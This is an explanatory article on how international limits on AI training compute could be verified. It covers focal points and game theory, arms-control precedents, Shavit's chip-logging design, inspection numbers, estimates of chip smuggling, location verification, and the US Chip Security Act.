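# Verifiability and focal points in proposed international agreements on AI computing power

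## Why would a limit on AI computing power have to be checkable?

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Current models are very large collections of numbers, which training adjusts by repeatedly passing data through the model on specialised chips. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. The total depends on how many chips are used, how fast they work and for how long. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need 10^7 seconds, or just under four months, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

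Many proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A state might have to declare a run above the threshold beforehand, or forbid it. Drafters like this measure because large runs need chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can in principle find. But nobody can tell from outside a data centre how many FLOP a run used. This is why there is interest in verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to an agreement. It is also why a common argument holds that rivals will not keep to a limit they cannot verify. That argument is nearly right, but it needs restating to account for several well-known limits that held without inspectors.

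### A place where both sides stop

States have no common sovereign to enforce their promises, so a limit between rivals needs another basis. The economist Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the parties' expectations of each other can provide one. He asked an admittedly unscientific sample of people to solve puzzles by matching one another's answers without communicating. Asked to meet someone in New York City with no agreed place or time, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon. Such an answer is a focal point (also called a Schelling point), an option that parties converge on because each expects the others to pick it, usually because it stands out.

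In the puzzle most similar to arms control, two commanders each wanted as much ground as possible without a fight. Without consulting each other, they each had to choose a line on a map for their troops to occupy, and the troops would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Well over half the players on each side drew their line along the river on the map, while the fifteen who did not drew fourteen different lines.

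Negotiators need a focal point even when they can talk to each other. Schelling reasoned that most negotiations have a range of outcomes that each party would accept over no deal, and each suspects that the other would concede a little more if pressed. Bargaining ends at "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat". A negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold that position, but one who retreats to 49 seems ready to keep conceding. On this account, a compute limit would hold because each government stops at it expecting the other to do the same, and the number would need some feature, such as roundness or precedent, to distinguish it from nearby numbers.

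### Trust and temptation

Two simple games illustrate how much a focal point can achieve. Their payoffs are hypothetical, not measured. In each game, two states choose whether to restrain their training runs or race. The table shows one state's payoffs in an assurance game; the rival's are the mirror image.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

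In this case, neither state wants to cheat if its rival restrains itself, because restraint then yields a payoff of 4 and racing only 3, perhaps because the dangers of a race fall on the winner as well. But each state fears restraining alone. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. A government that is only 60 per cent confident in its rival's restraint will therefore race, although both governments would have preferred the limit. A focal point can be enough to prevent this. If the limit is so conspicuous that each government expects the other to stop at it, p rises above 2/3 and each has its own reason to stop.

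Now suppose that a state which secretly breaks the limit gets 5 if its rival doesn't notice in time, because it builds a lead while the rival complies. If the rival does notice in time, both return to racing and get 2. In this temptation game, let q be the probability of timely detection. The expected payoff from cheating is 2q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 3q, and the payoff from complying is 4, so compliance is at least as good when q is 1/3 or more. Making the line more conspicuous does not change q. It may even make cheating more tempting, because a state that is more certain its rival will stop at the line can be more certain of gaining a lead by crossing it.

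The temptation to cheat also undermines trust between states that would both have kept the agreement. A government that knows its rival could cheat with little chance of discovery will lower its estimate of p. Once that estimate falls below 2/3, the government races too, even if it had intended to comply.

The cutoff of 1/3 depends on the payoffs in the example. In general it is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from undetected cheating, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff from mutual racing. Raising T from 5 to 10 increases the required chance of detection from 1/3 to 3/4. A government that expected the winner of an AI race to take nearly everything would therefore want detection to be nearly certain. The calculation also assumes that the injured party responds. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), reviewing a debate on nuclear abolition, ranked verification below enforcement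 and political relations, partly because someone would still have to deter or defeat the violator even if detection were perfect.

### Limits that held without inspectors

The European powers did not use poison gas against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War, and the United States fought in Korea without nuclear weapons. Neither restraint relied on inspectors. Schelling took both as evidence for focal points. A rule of "no gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom, and the line between nuclear and other weapons was equally clear. His *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in the blog Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), describes the understanding on gas as "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use".

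That threat was credible because a breach would have been obvious. Troops would have known if they were gassed, and nobody could have set off a nuclear weapon in Korea unnoticed. In the temptation game, q was close to 1 without any added verification. Both restraints also covered only the use of weapons, not possession, so neither side had to know what the other had stockpiled. Two wars are limited evidence, however, and the historian Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, criticizes Schelling for reading history too simplistically on subjects such as surprise attack and arms racing.

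Schelling did not think a conspicuous number was enough to sustain a limit on possessing weapons. Zero is about as conspicuous as a number can be, yet he argued against nuclear abolition in a late essay. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009), a reply to that essay, reports two of his objections, that nobody could verify abolition and that every government would expect the others to rearm at the start of a major war. Bollfrass answers that governments would weigh the drawbacks before rearming, and that powers that had agreed to disarm would also have set up robust enforcement. That may be so, but the agreement would then depend heavily on enforcement and not just on the choice of number.

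Formal treaties can also work without inspectors under similar conditions. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit the size, total tonnage and guns of their large warships, and these limits suppressed naval competition until the mid-1930s. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman attribute this to how easy the ships were to watch. Battleships were enormous and took years to build, usually in open yards, so spies and press reports were enough to check compliance. The same governments discussed limits on air forces but agreed on none, because aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work.

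The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has a ban as simple as "no gas", but a breach leaves little visible evidence. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. He draws on Vaynman and Volpe's work on technologies that are hard to tell apart from legitimate industry (*Dual Use Deception*, 2023). The Convention still has no standing international verification regime, and Daley adds that ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure of negotiations on one. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and by Coe and Vaynman's account it came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

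So the cases support the claim that a limit must be verifiable only in the sense that each side must be likely to notice a breach while it can still do something about it. Inspections are one way to notice, but not the only one. With AI, there is little time to act. Daley remarks that if a regime finds a forbidden training run only after the model exists and somebody has copied it, the discovery provides information but no warning.

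A cluster of thousands of chips is hard to hide, like a battleship, because it draws power and needs cooling. But like a fermenter, it has many uses, and the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Inspectors who find the building still learn little about how much training goes on inside, so technical proposals such as Yonadav Shavit's 2023 design for checking training runs rely on evidence from the chips themselves.

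### Three inspections or seven

"No nuclear tests" was as clear a limit as "no gas", and for a time the Soviet Union argued that a test ban would need no separate policing. Premier Nikolai Bulganin wrote to President Eisenhower in October 1956 that no state could explode a nuclear device without other countries recording it. Eisenhower replied in public that detection was certain only for the largest weapons. The exchange appears in *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, a U.S. State Department history of the negotiations.

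Underground tests were the main difficulty, because seismographs could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. In 1958, experts from eight Western and Communist countries agreed on a network of 170 to 180 land stations and ten ships, and accepted that inspectors would still need to visit the sites of some tremors. Data from later American tests showed that the recommended techniques worked less well than the experts had believed.

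The Soviet Union would allow no more than three visits a year. The United States had once suggested 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and came down to seven in February 1963. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Nikita Khrushchev, Bulganin's successor, regarded anything above three as amounting to spying, and that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many they needed. The two governments also disputed what the Americans had offered. After informal talks with the negotiator Arthur Dean, held without an interpreter, Soviet officials believed he would accept two to four visits, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area a visit could cover, who would be on the teams and which tremors would justify sending one.

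On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered, according to a telegram from the American envoy Averell Harriman quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Ten days later the negotiators initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides agreed that their existing systems could detect a violation. It left out underground tests, where they had no such agreement, except those that spread radioactive debris across a border. Politics also affected the timing, since Harriman suspected that Khrushchev chiefly wanted a treaty he could use to isolate China.

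### The cost of being watched

A state that means to comply might still refuse a few extra visits. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model in which one state may arm and another watches. In each period a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ, and if it has not yet succeeded the watcher detects it with probability τ. The arming state does not cheat covertly so long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

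S is the surplus that the deal creates, which the watcher can withdraw as punishment; W is what the state could obtain in a conflict once armed; V is what it gets after the deal collapses; k is the cost of arming; and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. This condition is a fuller version of the temptation game and sets a minimum for τ. Monitoring has to be better when the prize is bigger or the cheating state can seize it faster.

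Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never need to be perfect. In practice, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. This limits how open a state can be, because above a certain level of openness the other state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is below that level.

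Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction took place at Saddam's palaces and at sites of the security office that guarded him, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him. US officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s went better. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, until policymakers in Washington concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. A later proposal gave inspectors access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others, and the treaty followed. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so they provide better evidence that the trade-off between verification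 and security recurs than of how often it alone was decisive.

Instruments cannot determine how much detection is enough. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, concluded that judging another state's compliance is a political problem in its own right, and that opponents of an agreement exploit the difficulty of verifying it. Daley takes from her work the point that "adequate" verification is a political judgement about tolerable risk. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an example. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and Gerard Smith, who led the team, thought Nixon must have known that the demand had little chance. In the temptation game, instruments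 affect q, but the q that a government insists on depends on T, its own estimate of what a cheat would win.

Daley combines the two findings into a feedback loop for AI. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. The inspected state fears espionage, so it restricts access. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of espionage. AI speeds up the cycle, and better monitoring tools can leave less room for agreement, because tools that could identify a forbidden run could also infer a laboratory's schedule of experiments or the reliability of a country's computing base. The inspected state must also consider what future tools might extract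 from the records it hands over today.

This argument comes from nuclear history, and no AI agreement exists on which to test it. The missile talks moved in the opposite direction, towards narrower access and a deal. Daley's remedy resembles what the negotiators did there. He proposes channels that show whether a state is complying and reveal as little else as possible, in a form that the inspected state can audit. He calls this filterability and concedes that its success against a hostile state is conjecture. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful, concluding that with enough preparation the foreseeable difficulties for AI would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. That preparation includes developing privacy-preserving ways to check hardware, which did not yet exist in the form required.

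Even perfect monitoring secures compliance only if states prefer mutual restraint to an open race. In the temptation game, a state that is sure to be caught complies because it values mutual restraint at 4 and an open race at 2. A government that expected to win the race might value it at 5, and then no probability of detection would make it comply. As Daley says, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. He thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last; a leader that expected a lasting monopoly would have little reason to take part.

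## How could inspectors tell how much computing went into a model?

Chips in a data centre look the same to an inspector whether they are training a forbidden model, training a permitted one or answering customers' questions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design for telling these uses apart, and much of the later work builds on it. The Chinchilla of the title is a language model that the AI company DeepMind described in 2022.

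In this design, the verifier is the party that checks compliance, and the prover is the party that must show it. Shavit assumes that the prover would break the rule, but only if it could still appear compliant. The design therefore aims to ensure that any large forbidden run leaves evidence on the chips used, and that the verifier will probably sample at least one of those chips. Chips would save records of their work, owners would have to explain each record, and a shared directory would list every chip's owner so that no chip was left out of the sampling. A prover that refused to cooperate would no longer appear compliant.

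### What the chip records

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, among many chips. During training, each chip's memory holds an up-to-date piece of the model. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, pause the chip at random moments and copy that piece as a "weight snapshot". The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could prepare for it.

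The owner keeps the snapshot. The chip stores only a hash, a short code computed from the snapshot, or sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. Nobody can feasibly find different data that produce the same hash, so the verifier can detect whether the owner later substitutes another snapshot, even without having seen the model. This logging firmware is a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a function built into a chip or its firmware that reports or restricts how or where the chip is used. Nvidia set a commercial precedent by using firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips.

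A state with unlimited physical access to a chip could probably defeat these protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so the design also needs in-person inspections. Inspectors would choose chips at random and either visit them or have the servers brought to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering.

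Chips used for AI training also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish such jobs from AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt from the firmware's logging. The guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor, a limit that matters a great deal between rivals.

### How many chips to inspect

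A random sample of chips is useful only if the verifier has a complete list to draw from. Shavit's proposed list would start at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with fine enough detail. Monitors would count the chips made there, follow them through packaging and record each chip's identity number and owner. Owners would report resales and losses, and inspectors would test the list's accuracy each time they asked to see a particular chip.

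The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is then

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm/T)

where

- s is the number of chips inspected per monitoring period,
- p is the probability of catching a forbidden run that the verifier wants,
- H is the compute threshold in FLOP,
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day,
- T is the length of the training run in days,
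- C is the number of chips the prover owns,
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day, and
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days.

In the formula, H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by C gives their share of the owner's chips. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. The product of the two, x, is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. All s inspections miss with probability (1 − x)^s, and setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the logarithms in the formula. The factor Tm/T lowers the number of inspections needed per period, because a run that lasts for several periods gives inspectors several chances.

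Training Chinchilla took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, so about 18 of them could do this training in a year. If the owner has 1,000 chips, that is 1.8 per cent of them. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and the monitoring period is 30 days, a chip used in the training has a 95 per cent chance of holding a snapshot of it, so about 1.7 per cent of the owner's chips would hold one. Inspectors would then need about 132 inspections a year, or 11 every 30 days, for a 90 per cent chance of detection. For an owner with 100,000 chips, they would need about 13,300 a year, which is the same proportion of the stock. These figures match Shavit's table if the training run lasts 365 days. The table's caption gives 30 days, but that would change the 132 inspections to 118.

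A chip owner can do little to avoid detection by changing how many chips a training run uses and how long it lasts. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for a hundred times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, and proves that using more chips for less time doesn't lower it at all.

However, Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOP, twice the threshold in the formula. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped at the threshold. To detect runs smaller than 2H, a verifier can halve H in the formula, which roughly doubles the inspections. Shavit adds that missing a smaller violation may not matter much, because models improve slowly as compute increases. Detection also comes up to a month after the run has ended, which may be too late to act. Catching a run in progress would require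 an even lower H.

### An inspectorate for the whole world

Several owners could pool their chips for one run, and a government could order its companies to do so. Shavit proposes to solve this by sampling all the world's chips as if they had a single owner. For a run of 10^25 FLOP and a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this takes about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

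The number of inspections in that estimate depends on the total speed of all the chips, which Shavit assumed was equivalent to 30 million H100s. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip sales, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. For that stock, the same formula gives about 153,000 inspections a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which would require about 400,000 inspections a year and 400 inspectors.

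Even this may be too low, because Shavit used the H100's speed for 16-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, which chips process about twice as fast. Allowing for that doubles the inspectorate to 800, and extending the guarantee to every run above 10^25 FLOP, not just those above twice that amount, doubles it again to 1,600. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cut any of these figures by 90%. Governments could afford an inspectorate of this size, but nobody has tested the assumed ratio of 1,000 chips per inspector at scale.

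### Proving that the transcript is true

An inspector learns little from a snapshot alone, since it is a long string of numbers from an unknown part of an unknown model. The owner therefore has to supply a training transcript, a record of the data order, settings and intermediate states that would let someone retrace the run. The data and settings determine the weights almost completely, and a piece of a model has so many possible values that an unrelated run would practically never produce the same one. A genuine transcript that leads to the snapshot therefore shows what the chip was doing. The inspector can use it to calculate the training compute and to check compliance with rules about the data or the finished model's abilities.

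Inspectors would find it difficult to confirm that the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and small differences between machines would make the results diverge. The nearest existing method is proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling who had trained a model. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrains only the steps between them and checks that the result is close to the recorded one. Other researchers have since forged records that pass this check.

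Shavit needs a proof of training transcript, which is harder to achieve than proof of learning. In proof of learning, the forger is an outsider who has the model but not its training history. Here the forger is the prover, who knows the true history and, if it is a state, may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training run. An adequate protocol would nearly always accept a true transcript, take the verifier at most some time J, and leave the prover no way to reliably pass off a substantially different transcript in less than some time F. The verifier wants J to be small and F to be enormous. Shavit did not have such a protocol and left the problem open.

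Several measures would make it harder to misreport how much computing a training run used, though they wouldn't solve the problem. The owner has to commit to a transcript of the run before learning how the verifier will test it, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. An agreement could also require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, which would make it harder to disguise the run's length. Owners could record a hash of their data and settings before training begins, but this is difficult for some reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and the data don't exist beforehand.

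Transcripts would also expose the secrets that owners most want to protect. Shavit proposes checking them on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The owner first hands over only hashes of the data. Later it loads the data into the cluster, which confirms that the data match the hashes, retrains the chosen segments and reports a pass or a fail. The cluster can then also check whether the run followed the rules. This is close to what Daley calls filterability.

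The verifier has to trust that the machine computes correctly, though, and the prover has to trust that it leaks nothing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Owners would also have the burden of keeping transcripts for every run on a sampled chip, however small, with checkpoints that may each take up terabytes.

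### What the design would miss

Shavit concedes that the system would not cover many chips already in use. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find some of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts shipments at roughly 20 million by late 2025, though some of these chips have better security than earlier ones.

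Older chips should matter less as faster ones replace them, but this takes time. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. At full rated speed, 1,000 unmonitored H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days. Inspectors therefore can't reliably detect runs small enough to be done on unmonitored chips, even if the treaty sets a lower threshold.

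The design deliberately excludes small training runs. Small models can also do serious harm, but monitoring their training would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable. The design also does not cover what happens after training. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without being detected, and others can run them on consumer hardware.

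### Moving the evidence off the chip

Later researchers kept the idea of retracing declared work but relied less on the chip's own records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes logging by the chip as one of six largely independent layers of verification. Two others use separate devices. Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips and compare them with the owner's declared work, while sensors would measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

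The sensors allow what both surveys call compute accounting. The owner declares what its chips have been doing, and the verifier re-runs a sample of that work on a trusted cluster. The verifier also uses power readings to estimate the data centre's total computing. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of it, too few chip-hours remain for a large hidden run. Engineers could attach the sensors to existing chips, which would partly solve Shavit's problem with older hardware. But the approach works only for data centres that the verifier knows about, and it still depends on detecting false declarations.

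Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could avoid examining the chips' work by limiting the capacity of the connections out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a trained model can answer questions in text with far less. The limit could therefore leave enough capacity for text but not for efficient training across groups. Inspectors would need to be on site but would not need access to anyone's code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

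Scher and Thiergart are less confident about other parts of the problem. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so inspectors may have to monitor data centres with only about 5,000 chips. Better algorithms also make it harder to show that too little computing remains for a violation. Where the technology is not ready, they argue, governments can often give inspectors access instead, letting them count chips and install cameras.

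### What exists and what is only a design

The table sorts the main mechanisms by how close they are to use. In the table, "secure boot" means that a chip can start only with approved firmware, and "confidential computing" means that data stays hidden from a machine's operator while the machine processes it.

| Mechanism | Status | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Established in other fields | Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear |
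| Counting chips and installing cameras | Could start now | Owners must grant access |
| Secure boot and confidential computing | Some versions already in chips | May not withstand a state that holds the chip |
| Network taps with re-running of declared work | Prototype | Not yet shown on large clusters |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Design using mostly existing parts | Inspectors must stop owners from bypassing them |
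| Compute accounting with power sensors | Design | Needs reliable estimates of how much power each job should use |
| Weight-snapshot firmware | Design | Must distinguish AI training from other work |
| Proof of training transcript | Open research problem | No protocol known to resist a well-funded forger |
| Jointly trusted cluster | Design | Both sides must be able to secure it |

The evidence for prototypes comes from their developers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in August 2026. Amodo was building a pilot that combined network taps with re-running work on one rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing was operating a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tried to defeat the monitoring and published its results, including failures. Such attacks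 matter because Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round both the on-chip and off-chip layers until research has advanced substantially.

Judgements of how ready verification is depend on the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford and some twenty other institutions, concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will, but they estimate that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research first. These positions are compatible if governments accept intrusive inspections in the meantime, which the nuclear powers often refused to do.

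The most recent of these studies, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), is by Chinese and Western researchers. It divides the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. Shavit's earlier design appears to combine all three, using inspectors for oversight, transcripts for proof, and firmware and the chip directory for infrastructure. Shih and colleagues conclude that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

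Both countries would also have to trust the verification tools. A verifier may suspect that a chipmaker has helped its own government disable the chip's logging, and inspections wouldn't help unless the inspectors knew what an unaltered chip looked like. Shavit recommended open designs for the chip's security components, so that each side's engineers could search them for hidden functions. Engineers would still have to confirm that the installed chip matches the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

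## Who would keep track of the chips and carry out inspections?

Shavit's inspectors would draw their sample from a directory of the world's chips, so they would never examine a chip that was missing from it. Export controls provide the best evidence of how hard such a directory is to keep. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. In that piece, an interview, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a co-author of its 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and that each sale is an opportunity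 to divert it.

The figure is close to the median of 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Such numbers are uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90 per cent range runs from 211,000 chips to 1.09 million. Public allegations of diversion add up to only about 157,000 chips, and courts have not yet ruled on most of them. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion, though it considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. It combined the resulting estimate with one based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells.

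Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. At full rated speed, 2 per cent of those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but a verifier who had lost track of that many could not rule out a forbidden run.

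### Finding out where a chip is

Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is. CSET compared five methods: in-person inspections, video inspections, mail inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, only in-person inspections and a form of geolocation that uses timed signals met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

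An inspector on site can read serial numbers and see whether the chips are installed and running. Such visits can expose large gaps between the number of chips a company imported and the number at its sites. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. However, a visit shows only what was there that day, and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that owners can pass an audit by displaying replica servers that don't work. Visits also require staff, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, has so few that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible.

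A company attestation is much cheaper because the owner just has to declare where its chips are. The declaration shows only what the owner is willing to state formally, but if it is false, investigators have a claim to disprove. Some newer chips can also sign a report about themselves with a secret key, which makes the report harder to forge.

Timed signals can set a limit on how far a chip is from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Using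 several servers narrows the area further.

A chip's owner can delay its reply to the server but can't speed it up, so tampering tends to enlarge the area where the chip might be. That is itself a warning sign, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. The more serious weakness is that someone could extract the key from a smuggled chip and install it in another machine near the server, which would then answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

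Timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify a country but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. Even so, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. CSET recommends timed signals supplemented by a small number of visits.

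None of these methods shows what a chip is computing or for whom. An objection published in Tech Policy Press in 2025 was that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious gap in export controls, which are meant to keep computing power from particular users. It would matter less under a compute limit that applied to everyone, because if Singapore had joined the agreement, inspectors could check a run there regardless of who had rented the chips.

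### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location verification for exported chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

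Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could of course do what the bill required. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster cosponsors the bill, so his recollection is not neutral evidence.

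Nvidia's later conduct gives it some support. On 30 November the company said that it would require cloud firms outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying where chips are. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the roughly 20 million AI chips all manufacturers had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to firms that refused. The tool also relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia can evidently locate the chips of a customer who cooperates, but the association's doubts remain reasonable when a customer is trying to deceive it.

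The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time signalled support for a group of chip bills. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the package.

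Even if the law passes, it may not require the methods that CSET thinks work. The draft that Newsroom America describes would accept facility inspections, company attestations or timed signals. Faisal reports that the Commerce Department could require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, but CSET judged inventory software not secure enough.

### Chips that need permission to run

Location verification only reports where a chip is, but other hardware-enabled mechanisms would restrict what it can do. Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. He now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a chip's licence to be verified before the chip could connect. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), anticipates that regulators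 could one day remotely lock or slow down a chip found in a forbidden place.

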